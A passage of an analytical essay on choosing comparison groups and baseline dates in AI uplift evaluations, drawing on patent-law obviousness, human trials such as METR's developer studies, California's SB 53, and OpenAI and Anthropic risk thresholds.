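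The argument is sound, but the time and resources needed to test each suggestion also matter. Suppose one in ten of a model's suggestions works, independently of the others. Someone who tries 20 has about an 88% chance of finding at least one that works. An ordinary programmer who can run each trial in a minute on a computer would almost certainly succeed, but if each trial requires months of chemistry and animal tests, finding a suggestion that works would be a long research project.

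Under patent law's "obvious to try" doctrine, an invention may be obvious if the person of ordinary skill would have faced a finite number of known, predictable options and could reasonably have expected success. The patent attorneys Tull and Miller argue that AI could make an invention obvious even when there are too many options for a human to calculate. CCIA is more cautious because a model may produce more suggestions than people can test. A model that ranks the options reliably would therefore raise ordinary skill more than one that only generates a longer list.

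### Whether everything becomes obvious

Abbott and others worry that AI could eventually make most innovations obvious. If companies could not patent new drugs, they might abandon them before clinical trials. AI may make promising molecules cheap to find long before testing them becomes cheap. Ni cites estimates that developing a drug costs between $314 million and $4.46 billion, and industry figures showing that only 12% of drugs entering trials win US approval.

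CCIA is less worried because it expects a higher standard to push inventors towards more ambitious work. That fits the purpose of the obviousness test, but the argument is weaker for drugs, where the public may need someone to pay for trials even if the molecule was easy to find. This is a reason to reward the trials, but judging obviousness as if chemists didn't use AI would be a poor way to do it.

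Assuming the skilled person has AI would also let patent owners explain less about their inventions, as any rise in the level of skill does. CCIA notes that AI can already write much of the code needed to implement a software invention, which reduces the experimentation left to the reader. In drug discovery, AI may instead produce many failures that people have to sort through. Ni cites work suggesting that AI could help drug companies support broader claims with less experimental work. A court that assumed the person had AI when judging whether a description was adequate, but not when judging obviousness, would favour patent owners on both questions.

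### Replacing the test

Ni concludes that no version of the person of ordinary skill will work once advanced AI is common in drug development. He proposes replacing the obviousness test for new drug compounds with a standard called inventive commercial viability. A compound would have to be technically inventive and to have passed early regulatory review, as evidence that it had a realistic chance of becoming a treatment.

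Under this plan, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would offer faster review to companies that disclosed details of their models, data and training. It would assess the compound when the company applied to begin human trials, then pass selected findings to the USPTO, which would decide on the patent. Ni's best argument is that companies tend to tell the USPTO as little as possible but give the FDA a great deal of data to win approval, and that the FDA has strict duties to protect trade secrets.

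The plan would direct patents towards drugs that might help patients, but someone would still have to decide whether a compound was inventive enough, which is hard to do without comparing it with what others could have produced. The FDA's main concern before human trials is safety, and judging inventiveness would be new to it. Companies also usually apply for patents before preclinical research begins, so the evidence would arrive long after the application. Other industries often have no regulator to ask.

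Others would put more weight on evidence that courts already consider, such as a long-standing need or the failure of other researchers. Haque, Rose and DeSetto would add evidence about how specialised and proprietary the training data were. Ni objects that courts require such evidence to relate to the invention itself, and that rewarding private data would encourage companies to hoard it.

Ni suggests that, until the law changes, applicants rely on discoveries that AI is less likely to make obvious. These may include drugs that act on a previously unknown biological target or have an unexpected property, such as being non-addictive.

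### What *AliveCor v. Apple* decided

Ni reads *AliveCor v. Apple* as endorsing the idea that the person of ordinary skill has access to machine learning. He argues that drug researchers of ordinary skill could now use any machine learning algorithm in the prior art, whatever its original purpose. The opinion (FindLaw, *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc*) supports a narrower conclusion.

AliveCor owned three patents on detecting irregular heartbeats. In one version, a smartwatch uses light to monitor the wearer's pulse and, if it finds an irregularity, alerts the wearer to record an electrocardiogram (ECG), an electrical measurement of the heart. Some of the patent claims added a machine learning algorithm to detect the problem but did not require any particular type.

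Apple challenged the patents at the USPTO's appeal board. Apple relied on an earlier patent application for a wrist-worn monitor that used both kinds of measurement, and on papers from 1997 and 2012 that applied machine learning to heart data. AliveCor replied that the papers had not used machine learning in the way its patents did. The board found the claims obvious, and the Federal Circuit agreed in March 2025. The court cited *KSR* and held that a person of ordinary skill could take the general idea of machine learning from the papers and apply it to the watch's pulse data.

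Machine learning was therefore part of the product that AliveCor wanted to patent. The court did not consider whether the inventors had used AI to design the product, or whether an ordinary engineer would have done so. It would have reasoned in much the same way if the papers had described a new battery and AliveCor had put it in a watch.

The court also found no error in the board's decision that ordinary skill in this case did not require advanced expertise in computer science and machine learning. AliveCor had complained that Apple's expert witness, who had extensive experience with tools for detecting heart conditions, knew too little about machine learning. But the claims mentioned machine learning only in general terms, so general knowledge of it was enough.

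*AliveCor* does support a rising standard in one respect, by confirming that courts can treat machine learning as a known technique and expect an ordinary practitioner to adapt it to a related use. A later court could extend this to AI that people use while inventing, but it would need evidence that practitioners in the field used such tools at the filing date. The decision provides no rule for how many practitioners must have used them, or which model they should have had.

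A judge at the US International Trade Commission reached a different outcome on the same patents and upheld various claims. The judge thought Apple had a strong case for obviousness but found it outweighed by other evidence, including unusual praise from the industry and some commercial success. The Federal Circuit did not weigh that evidence because AliveCor had never raised the issue with the board. Such evidence can change the result without anyone having to decide what an ordinary engineer could do with AI.

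### What the patent offices have done

The USPTO's 2024 request was not guidance and did not change how examiners work. In July 2025, Baker Botts still described guidance on the question as something the office might issue.

The office's own generative AI tools help examiners compare patent claims with the prior art and analyse obviousness. Messinger reports in *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool* that officials confirmed these tools apply the conventional standard, which does not assume the person of ordinary skill has a wide-ranging AI tool. The office writes this requirement into its specifications for developers, and the officials said they were still watching the case law.

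This cautious default avoids treating the abilities of an examiner's AI tools as ordinary skill. A tool that helps an examiner find and compare documents may be far more capable than anything practitioners had when the inventor applied. If its abilities counted as ordinary skill, every upgrade to the office's software would make old inventions look more obvious. But the default could become outdated in fields where nearly everyone uses AI, and the officials' statement does not bind the courts.

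The European Patent Office's appeal boards have faced the issue in T 1193/23 and T 206/22, where parties offered chatbot answers as evidence. In T 1193/23, the board would not assume that a chatbot's answer correctly showed how a skilled person would have understood a term at the relevant date. The user did not know what data the model was trained on, and the answer could depend on the exact wording of the question. The board suggested specialist literature as better evidence.

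That ruling concerns how to prove what skilled people understood, and it leaves open which tools they use. A board could reject a chatbot's answer as evidence and still find, from a survey or testimony, that practitioners in the field routinely used chatbots.

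## Deciding which tools the comparison group may use

An evaluator decides which tools participants may use by controlling what their laptops can access. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many capability thresholds refer to raising human abilities or automating expert work but don't specify whether the people in the comparison have AI. The evaluator then has to choose, and that choice can affect the result more than the model does.

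### What each control condition measures

The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had made very different choices. Some allowed control participants only basic internet search or other non-AI tools, while others gave them access to human experts or alternative software. Each option answers its own question:

| What the comparison group has | Question the result answers |
|---|---|
| No tools | What does the model add to what people remember? |
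| Books and papers | What does it add once people have the right documents? |
| Internet search without AI answers | What does it add to what people can find and understand by themselves? |
| Specialist software | What does it add to the programs the field already uses? |
| An older or freely downloadable AI model | What does this release add to the AI people can already get? |
| A human adviser | Can the model replace a knowledgeable helper? |

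Almost nobody works without tools outside an exam. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving control participants the search engines and documentation they would normally have, because taking these away makes unassisted people look less capable than they are. A short test without tools is still a good way to check that supposed novices are novices.

Books and papers can help participants more than the whole internet does if the evaluator picks exactly the right ones. Participants then skip the search, which may be the hardest part of the job, and the comparison leaves out any help the model gives in finding papers. Patent law's all-knowing practitioner creates the same problem. Someone who doesn't know the solution should choose the documents.

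Specialist software should normally go to both groups. If only the control group has it, the study compares the model with the software. Giving it to both groups means the result includes any help the model gives in operating the software, which could be most of the benefit for a novice who couldn't configure it alone.

If the comparison group may use an older AI model, the evaluation should specify more than the model's name, because a hosted chatbot that refuses dangerous questions is a different tool from a downloaded model with its refusals removed.

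If the comparison group has a human adviser, the comparison no longer measures uplift as defined earlier, because the adviser takes the model's place. This design suits thresholds that describe the model as a substitute for a person, such as OpenAI's comparison with a mid-career engineer. The evaluator has to specify the adviser's skill and hours. An attacker would also have to find an adviser willing to help, so the group's score measures the help the model could replace rather than what attackers already have.

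Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing the model alone on the same task, which helps explain the result even though it isn't a control group. If novices with the model score 35 and the model alone scores 60, the novices are failing to use much of what the model offers. If the model alone also scores 35, the novices may be doing little more than copying its answers.

### AI answers inside search

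The term "internet only" used to mean that a group worked without AI. Google began showing AI-written summaries above its search results to all US users in May 2024, and other search engines have similar features. A participant who types an ordinary question into a search box may now receive a language model's answer without asking for one.

The effect on a trial could be large. In the invented scores used earlier, novices averaged 20 with search alone and 35 with the tested model. Suppose AI summaries raise the search group's average to 26 but don't help people who already have the tested model. Measured uplift would fall from 15 points to 9, below the 10-point gain that Gupta and colleagues require for material uplift, even though the tested model is as helpful as before.

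A search engine might also summarise background science but show only links for a sensitive step, so the control group would get AI help with the easy parts of the task but not the hard ones.

One response is to remove the AI answers. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed using restricted laptops and blocking sites at the network level. But blocking chatbot websites won't remove the AI summaries that appear on search results pages. The evaluator needs a search service or setting that leaves them out, and should test it beforehand with questions participants are likely to ask. Some of the remaining pages will still contain AI-written text, which no filter reliably catches.

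The evaluator could instead leave AI search summaries on for both groups. This is a reasonable way to measure what the model adds to current search, provided the evaluator discloses it in the report, since readers can no longer tell from "participants had internet access" whether the control group had AI.

### How reference materials changed physicians' scores

A Microsoft study of medical diagnosis gives an idea of how much tools can matter, because Microsoft has published physicians' scores under different rules about what they could consult. The study compares an AI system with doctors instead of measuring uplift, and it doesn't test dangerous capabilities.

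*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. The physician or AI system sees a short description of a patient, asks questions and orders tests, then commits to a diagnosis. Twenty-one generalists from the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, worked on the 56 most recent cases. They could not use search engines, language models or other online sources of medical information, and they got 19.9% right.

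Nori and colleagues imposed the ban because the cases are online, so a search might have revealed the answer, and because some search engines offer AI summaries that could have given hints. They wanted to measure the physicians' "intrinsic diagnostic capabilities", but acknowledged that physicians in practice can consult textbooks, colleagues, treatment guidelines and even language models.

The version published in *Science* in October 2026 included physicians who had textbooks and online references. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians scored 36% on the complex cases with these references and 22% without them, while Microsoft's system scored 83%.

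The 14-point gap within the *Science* study is a better estimate of what the references add than the 16-point gap between the preprint's 19.9% and the study's 36%. The score without references also differs between the two versions by about two points, which tools cannot explain. That difference could come from a change in the physicians, the cases or the scoring, or from chance, since the preprint's figure rests on 764 diagnoses. Even the 14-point gap isolates the effect of the references only if they were assigned at random, whether by physician or by case, and if both groups faced equally hard cases. Time could also affect the gap, because people who look things up may work for longer than the preprint's average of 11.8 minutes per case.

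If the 14 points are mostly due to the references, closed-book testing understated these physicians' accuracy by more than a third. It also exaggerated the AI system's advantage. The preprint's abstract describes the system as four times as accurate as physicians, but the *Science* figures give a ratio of 2.3 against physicians with references. The ban on references in effect restricted only the humans, because a language model has already absorbed a great deal of medical text in training.

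The lead over physicians is still very large when references are allowed, at 47 points. It would probably have been smaller against physicians who could use an ordinary AI model. In the preprint, OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% by itself with simple instructions, while one version of Microsoft's system built on o3 scored 81.9%. The difference was not statistically significant, although the system spent much less on tests. Only testing a group of physicians with o3 could show whether they would score higher than o3 alone, or lower because they overruled its correct answers.

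The physicians also had no colleagues to consult. A generalist would refer many of these patients to a specialist, and EconoTimes points out that Microsoft did not compare its system with specialist teams. Nori et al. themselves ask whether the right comparison is an individual physician or a hospital's whole mix of generalists and specialists.

### Which tools experts should have

Experts lose more than novices when evaluators take tools away, because part of their skill is knowing which database to open, which program to run and whom to call. An expert with only a web browser may perform well below her normal level. If the model can search the web and run code, "matches an expert" then means that it matches an expert working without her usual tools.

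Evaluators should consider which tools are normal for the task, not just for the profession. AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* reports an American Medical Association survey in which more than 81% of physicians said they used AI in their practices in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. But the most common uses were summarising research and writing clinical notes. The survey does not show that most physicians diagnose patients with AI, so it does not justify treating AI as an ordinary diagnostic tool.

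An expert-equivalence claim is also nearly impossible to establish if the experts can use the model under test. An expert who copied every answer would match the model's score, so the model could outscore experts only where they made its answers worse. Letting experts use the previous model has a similar but milder effect, because the standard then rises with each release.

Which tools to allow depends on the danger being evaluated. If the concern is that a model supplies skills that used to take years of training, the experts should have their field's usual tools but not general-purpose AI. Their score then represents the skill the model would replace. If the question is whether an AI company still needs its human researchers, the comparison group should be researchers who use AI, since that is how they work.

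### Professionals who no longer work without AI

Withholding AI from people who normally use it can set the baseline too low. A programmer who has worked with AI every day for a year may have forgotten commands she no longer types, or organised her work around the tool. Her score without AI could be lower than that of a similar programmer who never adopted it, and the comparison would then overstate how much the model helps someone starting without it.

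METR's trials with software developers show how quickly such a control condition can become difficult to run. In the trial it published in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects where they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, so each developer served as their own comparison. The developers kept all their other tools on the tasks without AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude models that were current at the time.

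The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%. They took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The control condition was realistic for that group at that time because they were experts on their own code and many had little experience with Cursor, so working without it was still normal.

METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026. Developers returning from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. The intervals for both estimates included zero. METR considered the results unreliable and thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because the study was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30%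 to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

Randomisation can't correct for tasks that never enter the study. Suppose every task takes two hours without AI. AI cuts the time to one hour on half of the tasks and makes no difference on the rest, so it saves 25% overall. If developers hold back half of the tasks on which AI helps, the other half make up only a third of the tasks in the study, and the measured saving falls to about 17%.

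This bias makes AI look less useful, while participants' lack of practice at working without AI makes it look more useful. There is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. Evaluators can reduce them by having participants commit to a list of tasks before learning the rules, paying enough to keep people who dislike working without AI, and allowing a few days' practice without it. If too many people still refuse to work without AI, it is better to let the control group keep its usual AI tools and give the other group the new model. The comparison then measures what the new model adds to current practice, rather than what AI adds to unaided work.

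### What SB 53 counts as public information

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, may also affect which tools belong in the comparison. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. That risk includes a model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

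The definition leaves out risk from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form", but only if the information is available from "a source other than a foundation model". The law defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

Textbooks, journals and ordinary websites therefore count as public sources, but other companies' chatbots and older general-purpose models that anyone can download do not. A developer cannot rely on this exclusion by showing that its model provides only information that a competitor's model already provides. A narrow program, such as one that only predicts protein structures, may count as a public source because it is not a foundation model in this sense.

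For a trial meant to help determine whether SB 53's exclusion applies, the natural control group has internet access with AI answers removed, because an AI summary on a search page comes from a foundation model even if the pages it draws on do not. SB 53 doesn't require this trial or any particular control group, but a trial in which the control group had an older chatbot would provide little evidence about whether the exclusion applies.

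The phrase "substantially similar form" is harder to apply. Facts scattered across 40 papers may together contain a full set of instructions, but they are not obviously similar to it in form. If people with the model can assemble those facts and people with ordinary search cannot, that is some evidence that the form matters. Advice on a user's own failed experiment is even less likely to have a public equivalent. The wording therefore avoids patent law's assumption that a practitioner knows everything public, at least when the model assembles the public information.

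This can conflict with a developer's own framework. Microsoft's framework, as noted earlier, counts open-weight models among the tools people already have. If people using a new model score three points higher than people using an older open-weight model, and 15 points higher than people using ordinary search, the new model could look unremarkable under Microsoft's approach. The law, however, would not let the developer include the older model in the baseline.

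### Two patent rules applied to one control group

The patent debate produced two rules that evaluators could adopt. One gives the ordinary practitioner the tools in common use, and the other gives them the best tools available. Suppose an evaluator surveys people who meet the trial's definition of a novice and finds that nearly all of them use a search engine that shows AI answers, but only 15% have ever run a downloadable AI model. The first rule would give the comparison group the search engine, and the second would give it the older model from the earlier example, which is the best tool any of them could get.

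| Rule for the control group | Tools | Control average | Uplift from the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Search with AI answers removed | 20 | 15 |
| Tools in ordinary use | Search with AI answers | 26 | 9 |
| Best available tools | Search and the older downloadable model | 32 | 3 |

The novices, task and tested model are the same in every row. If the threshold for material uplift were 10 points, only the comparison without AI would meet it.

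There is a good reason to assume ordinary tools in patent law, where the question is what a field would have produced anyway. That reason applies poorly to attackers. Someone planning serious harm may be willing to spend a weekend installing unfamiliar software, and the 15% who can already run a downloadable model may include a disproportionate share of the people of concern. For these people, the best-available rule gives a more accurate estimate of what one more release adds.

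However, it is also the rule that most favours the developer. A competitor's careless release of a powerful open-weight model would immediately reduce the uplift that everyone else measures. Evaluators may also read "best available" as "best that exists", when it should mean the best tool this kind of person could find, install and operate. If the evaluator installs the older model and gives participants a guide to using it, the control average of 32 includes help that a lone novice would not get. If novices who had to set it up themselves averaged 27, because some gave up, uplift would be 8 points instead of 3. A developer that wants to count an existing tool in the baseline should include the setup in the task, or show that novices can manage it.

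### When a second control group is worth its cost

A trial can include two control groups, one with search but no AI and another with the best AI model that participants could realistically obtain. The cost of adding the second group depends on how small a difference the evaluator needs to detect. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

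| Comparison | True difference | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Tested model against search | 15 points | About 16 |
| Older model against search | 12 points | About 25 |
| Tested model against older model | 3 points | About 390 |

A trial with 25 people in each of three groups could probably show that both models help novices a great deal, but not that the tested model adds almost nothing to the older one. If the observed difference between the models were three points, the 95% interval would run from about −5.5 to 11.5, which includes gains above the 10-point bar. The statement "We found no significant difference from existing models" would be true, but it would be weak evidence that the tested model adds little.

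Evaluators should pay for the second group when the two comparisons could lead to different decisions. The clearest case is the release of an open-weight model, because the release is irreversible and the developer is likely to argue that similar models are already available. A second group is also justified when the developer's framework includes existing AI models in its baseline and a law or another threshold does not.

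A single control group using search without AI is enough if the model falls well short of the bar against it and the interval is narrow enough to rule out a larger effect, because giving the control group better tools would usually only shrink the difference. A developer also doesn't need a second group with better tools if it is prepared to apply the stronger safeguards whenever the model clears the bar against search. The money would be better spent on a larger first comparison.

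Before recruiting anyone, the evaluator can cheaply test the older and newer models on the task without human participants. If the newer model scores far higher, a second group is worth recruiting to find out whether novices can use the advantage. If the two score about the same, novices will probably do about as well with either, though one model may still give beginners clearer explanations.

If there is money for only one control group and the threshold doesn't specify its tools, search with AI answers removed is usually a better choice than an existing model. Reflection AI's trial, which lacked a search-only group, shows the risk of choosing only an existing model. Researchers can add a group with the existing model later to estimate that model's contribution, but its participants will be recruited at a different time and not randomly assigned alongside the others.

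## Fixing the date of the baseline

A group described as "novices with the tools people normally use" is more capable in 2026 than in 2021, so an evaluator who has chosen the people, their skill and their tools must also choose a date. A fixed-date baseline uses the tools or performance of a named past date. A current baseline uses the tools people have when the test takes place, including other AI models.

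### Four steps of six points

Suppose novices with search but no AI average 20 out of 100 on a dangerous planning task, and the threshold for material uplift is 10 points. Over the next few years, four successive models raise the average for novices with AI help.

| Model | Assisted average | Uplift over the previous model | Uplift over the starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | 6 (over search alone) | 6 |
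| Second | 32 | 6 | 12 |
| Third | 38 | 6 | 18 |
| Fourth | 44 | 6 | 24 |

The second model already reaches the threshold when measured against the starting date, and the fourth is at more than twice the threshold, even though no model reaches it when measured against what came just before it.

The step-by-step result also depends on the release schedule. A developer that skipped the first three models and released only the fourth would have to report a gain of 24 points. Releasing more often makes each step smaller, but novices end up just as capable. The four models could also come from four companies, each of which could truthfully report that it added only 6 points.

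Small steps are hard to detect too. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the earlier example, a trial needs nearly 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference. It needs fewer than ten per group to have the same chance of detecting a 24-point difference. A trial with 25 people per group would miss a real 6-point step about 70% of the time, so a series of such trials could keep finding "no significant difference" while the novices' average more than doubled.

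One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Each small change in the reference point looks harmless, but together they hide a large change in what people can do. Developers also have to guard against keeping a baseline too long, because Paskov and colleagues warn that an outdated one can produce comparisons that no longer match real conditions.

### Which thresholds carry a date

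Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, measures a model's help to novices in biology and chemistry "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". This baseline excludes ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. "Unlimited access" gives the comparison group resources that most real novices lack, such as paid journals and specialist software.

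A strict reading of the 2021 date also excludes later papers, but a search-only group in 2026 can read five more years of them. If those papers raised the group's average from 20 to 24, the fourth model's measured uplift would fall from 24 points to 20. Removing AI from a present-day search engine recreates the kind of tool people had in 2021, but people can still use it to find newer information.

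OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement use a later year and measure people instead of tools. The High threshold compares a model's effect on OpenAI's researchers with "those researchers' 2024 baseline". One way to reach the Critical threshold is to produce a new generation of model "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that the same progress took about 20 weeks in 2024.

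OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds have no baseline date because they describe what a model can do, not what it adds to what people can already do. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra had reached the Critical level, meaning that with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Such a threshold doesn't depend on a comparison group, but it can still become harder or easier to reach as the target systems change. If defenders use AI to fix flaws, a well-protected system in 2027 will be harder to break into than one in 2025, so a model will need more skill to reach the same level.

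Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, includes a date in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote explains that "otherwise" could mean, for example, in a world with "access only to the best AI models as of 2023". Without such a date, a 2026 model could not reach the threshold if a 2025 model had already replaced the specialist, because the team would no longer need to recruit one.

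OpenAI's baseline date is before modern chatbots, while Anthropic's comparison group can use the chatbots of 2023. If the first model in the example were the best of 2023, the fourth would add 24 points under a rule like OpenAI's and 18 under a rule like Anthropic's. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, which concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, has no date.

Other developers compare a model with whatever is available now. Microsoft's framework does so explicitly, and Reflection AI's "Limited" rating refers to comparable open-weight models. Gupta and colleagues define material uplift relative to "other publicly available research or tools", also without a date. Read literally, that baseline now includes AI models that anyone can download, and it will change as new tools are released. Their control group had a traditional search engine, which is closer to an older baseline.

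| Threshold or rating | What it compares the model with | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Tools | 2021 |
| OpenAI, High, AI self-improvement | Its researchers' performance | 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical, AI self-improvement | Its own pace of progress | 2024 |
| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | The best AI models (given as an example) | 2023 |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Progress before AI contributed significantly | No year |
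| Gupta and colleagues, material uplift | Public research and tools | None |
| Microsoft | Available tools, including open-weight models | Current |
| Reflection AI, "Limited" | Comparable open-weight models | Current |

### Past rates of progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research used to refer to a specific period. In version 3.0, from February 2026, the threshold was AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) explained in its update log that readers could take this to mean doubling either researchers' productivity or progress itself, and clarified in version 3.1 that it meant progress.

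Version 3.4 specifies no years. One way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to observe or expect "double the rate of progress" compared with both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling.

In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement.

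Excluding AI-assisted progress keeps this baseline from rising as AI speeds up research. If AI had already raised the yearly improvement to 27-fold and Anthropic took that as the new normal, doubling the pace of progress would require a 729-fold improvement in a year. The disadvantage is that someone has to judge when AI's contribution became significant, which is harder than checking whether a year falls between 2018 and 2024.

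Comparing with the past can also give a different answer from comparing with what would have happened without AI. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been, but no faster than before. Anthropic considered such a case when it wrote version 3.4 and decided it would not meet the threshold, because steady progress gives less reason to expect runaway acceleration. That is sensible for a threshold meant to detect acceleration, but the result doesn't show that AI contributes little to research.

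The threshold also applies to the company's expected progress, so Anthropic can reach it before any single model does. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a system card judging, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that Anthropic's July models were already past the company's early warning threshold. Even with a carefully defined baseline, people can disagree about when a model or company has crossed a threshold.

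### When a rival releases a similar model

A developer can keep a fixed date for its framework's threshold and still take rivals into account when it chooses safeguards, as OpenAI does. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which oversees the framework internally, considers the risk from other developers' models when it judges whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient.

A separate clause on "marginal risk" applies when a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm the release, it may adjust its own requirements, but it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival while sharing information to support that claim.

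The clause changes the safeguards but not the capability finding. A model that gives novices enough help relative to 2021 is still rated High, no matter how many competitors have matched it. This is better than moving the baseline, because the public can see that the danger remains and that OpenAI has chosen to respond differently.

But staying more protective than a careless rival may not require much protection. The condition about overall risk therefore has to provide most of the limit on how far OpenAI lowers its safeguards, and it is the hardest condition to check. The clause also doesn't explicitly require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves or withdraws its model.

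Anthropic's approach has changed more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

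Anthropic now allows itself to justify going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' systems already pose similar risks. If it uses this argument when the industry-wide risk is high, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is small.

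Competitors can also increase Anthropic's obligations. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with similarly advanced models can make a strong case for safety, it commits to matching or exceeding their protection and to delaying its own models until it can do so. If it has a clear lead in such models, it commits to delaying them as needed to make a strong case for safety itself.

Anthropic's argument about a unilateral pause is reasonable, but every developer can make it at the same time. In the four-step example, four companies could each correctly argue that stopping alone would prevent only 6 points of uplift. Only a rule that applies to all of them would address the other 18 points.

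### Arguments for a fixed date and a current baseline

If the baseline's date is fixed, the measured effect includes everything AI has added since that date, so a series of small releases or a rival's careless release can't hide the total.

When older models cannot be withdrawn, as with open weights, critics are right that a fixed date attributes to the newest model gains that older ones already made possible. Novices could reach 38 with the third model, so withholding the fourth would prevent only the last 6 points. But a developer can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. If it counts that model as part of the baseline, it is using one release to justify the next.

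A developer should therefore count only the tools it cannot withdraw. If it runs all four models on its own servers and nobody else offers anything similar, the starting point is still 20 and the fourth model adds 24 points. If the first two are open-weight, the starting point is 32 and the fourth adds 12 points, which is still above the threshold.

A threshold based on a fixed date may also stop distinguishing between models, because eventually every new model will exceed it. That would be a serious defect if the threshold were used to rank models, but it matters less in a rule about safeguards, since every model that can help novices cause severe harm needs them.

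A current baseline isolates what a release changes. If people can already score 38 with a model they can download, it is useful for someone deciding whether to publish another model to know that it would raise their score to 44. A current baseline also draws attention to the releases that make the most difference, whereas results against a fixed-date baseline may look much the same for every model.

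This comparison is accurate only if the older model is the version attackers can use. OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, so that refusals don't hide what the models can do. Suppose novices score 38 with such a version of the third model but only 28 with the public version, which refuses most of their questions. Releasing the fourth model without safeguards would then add 16 points to novices' scores, not 6. Comparing the two models without refusals measures technical progress, which can be much smaller than the change in what attackers can do.

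Even an accurate current baseline does not measure the increases in capability that came before it. A developer that uses one to decide on safeguards should keep a running total of these increases, which again requires a fixed starting date.

### When both groups succeed

Suppose novices with the best existing tools average 92 out of 100, and novices with a new model average 94. Uplift is only 2 points, but nearly everyone can do the dangerous task. Uplift could not have reached the 10-point threshold in this trial, because the control group averaged only 8 points below the maximum. As existing tools improve, a threshold based on the difference between groups becomes impossible to meet just when the ability is most widespread.

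Since people succeed without the new model, safeguards on it may achieve nothing when that model is considered alone. But uplift would also be zero if everyone failed both with and without the model, and the two results call for different responses.

A control group without AI helps explain why both groups did well. If this control group scores 20, the ability came from earlier AI models. Developers then need to consider safeguards on all capable models, including those already on sale, and governments need defences that work even when attackers have AI. If it scores 90, the danger did not depend on AI, and controls on materials or equipment are likely to help more than restrictions on models. OpenAI's criteria exclude such a danger from the risks it tracks.

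High scores in every group may also mean the test is too easy. An evaluator might have asked participants to describe a procedure that is simple on paper but very difficult in a laboratory. Before treating the result as evidence of widespread danger, the evaluator should add the difficult steps and see whether participants still succeed.

### What the filing date does in patent law

Patent law judges each claim by its own filing date, which stays fixed, so later claims face a higher standard. A claim filed in 2026 has to be non-obvious over five more years of prior art than one filed in 2021.

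Evaluators should copy patent law's rule that nobody can move the date after seeing the result, but not its practice of moving the date forward for each new product. If four inventors each make an obvious improvement on the last one's machine, none of them gets a patent, even if the fourth machine is far better than anything from 2021. The public loses nothing, because ordinary practitioners would have made each improvement anyway. But if four AI models each escape stronger safeguards because each is compared with a current baseline, the public is still exposed to the 24-point increase in what novices can do.

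A current baseline also gives developers a different incentive from the one patent law gives inventors. A developer can benefit from having released an earlier model, because it makes the next one look less important, whereas an inventor's own earlier publication can count against a later patent (in the United States, after a one-year grace period).

### Recreating an earlier control group

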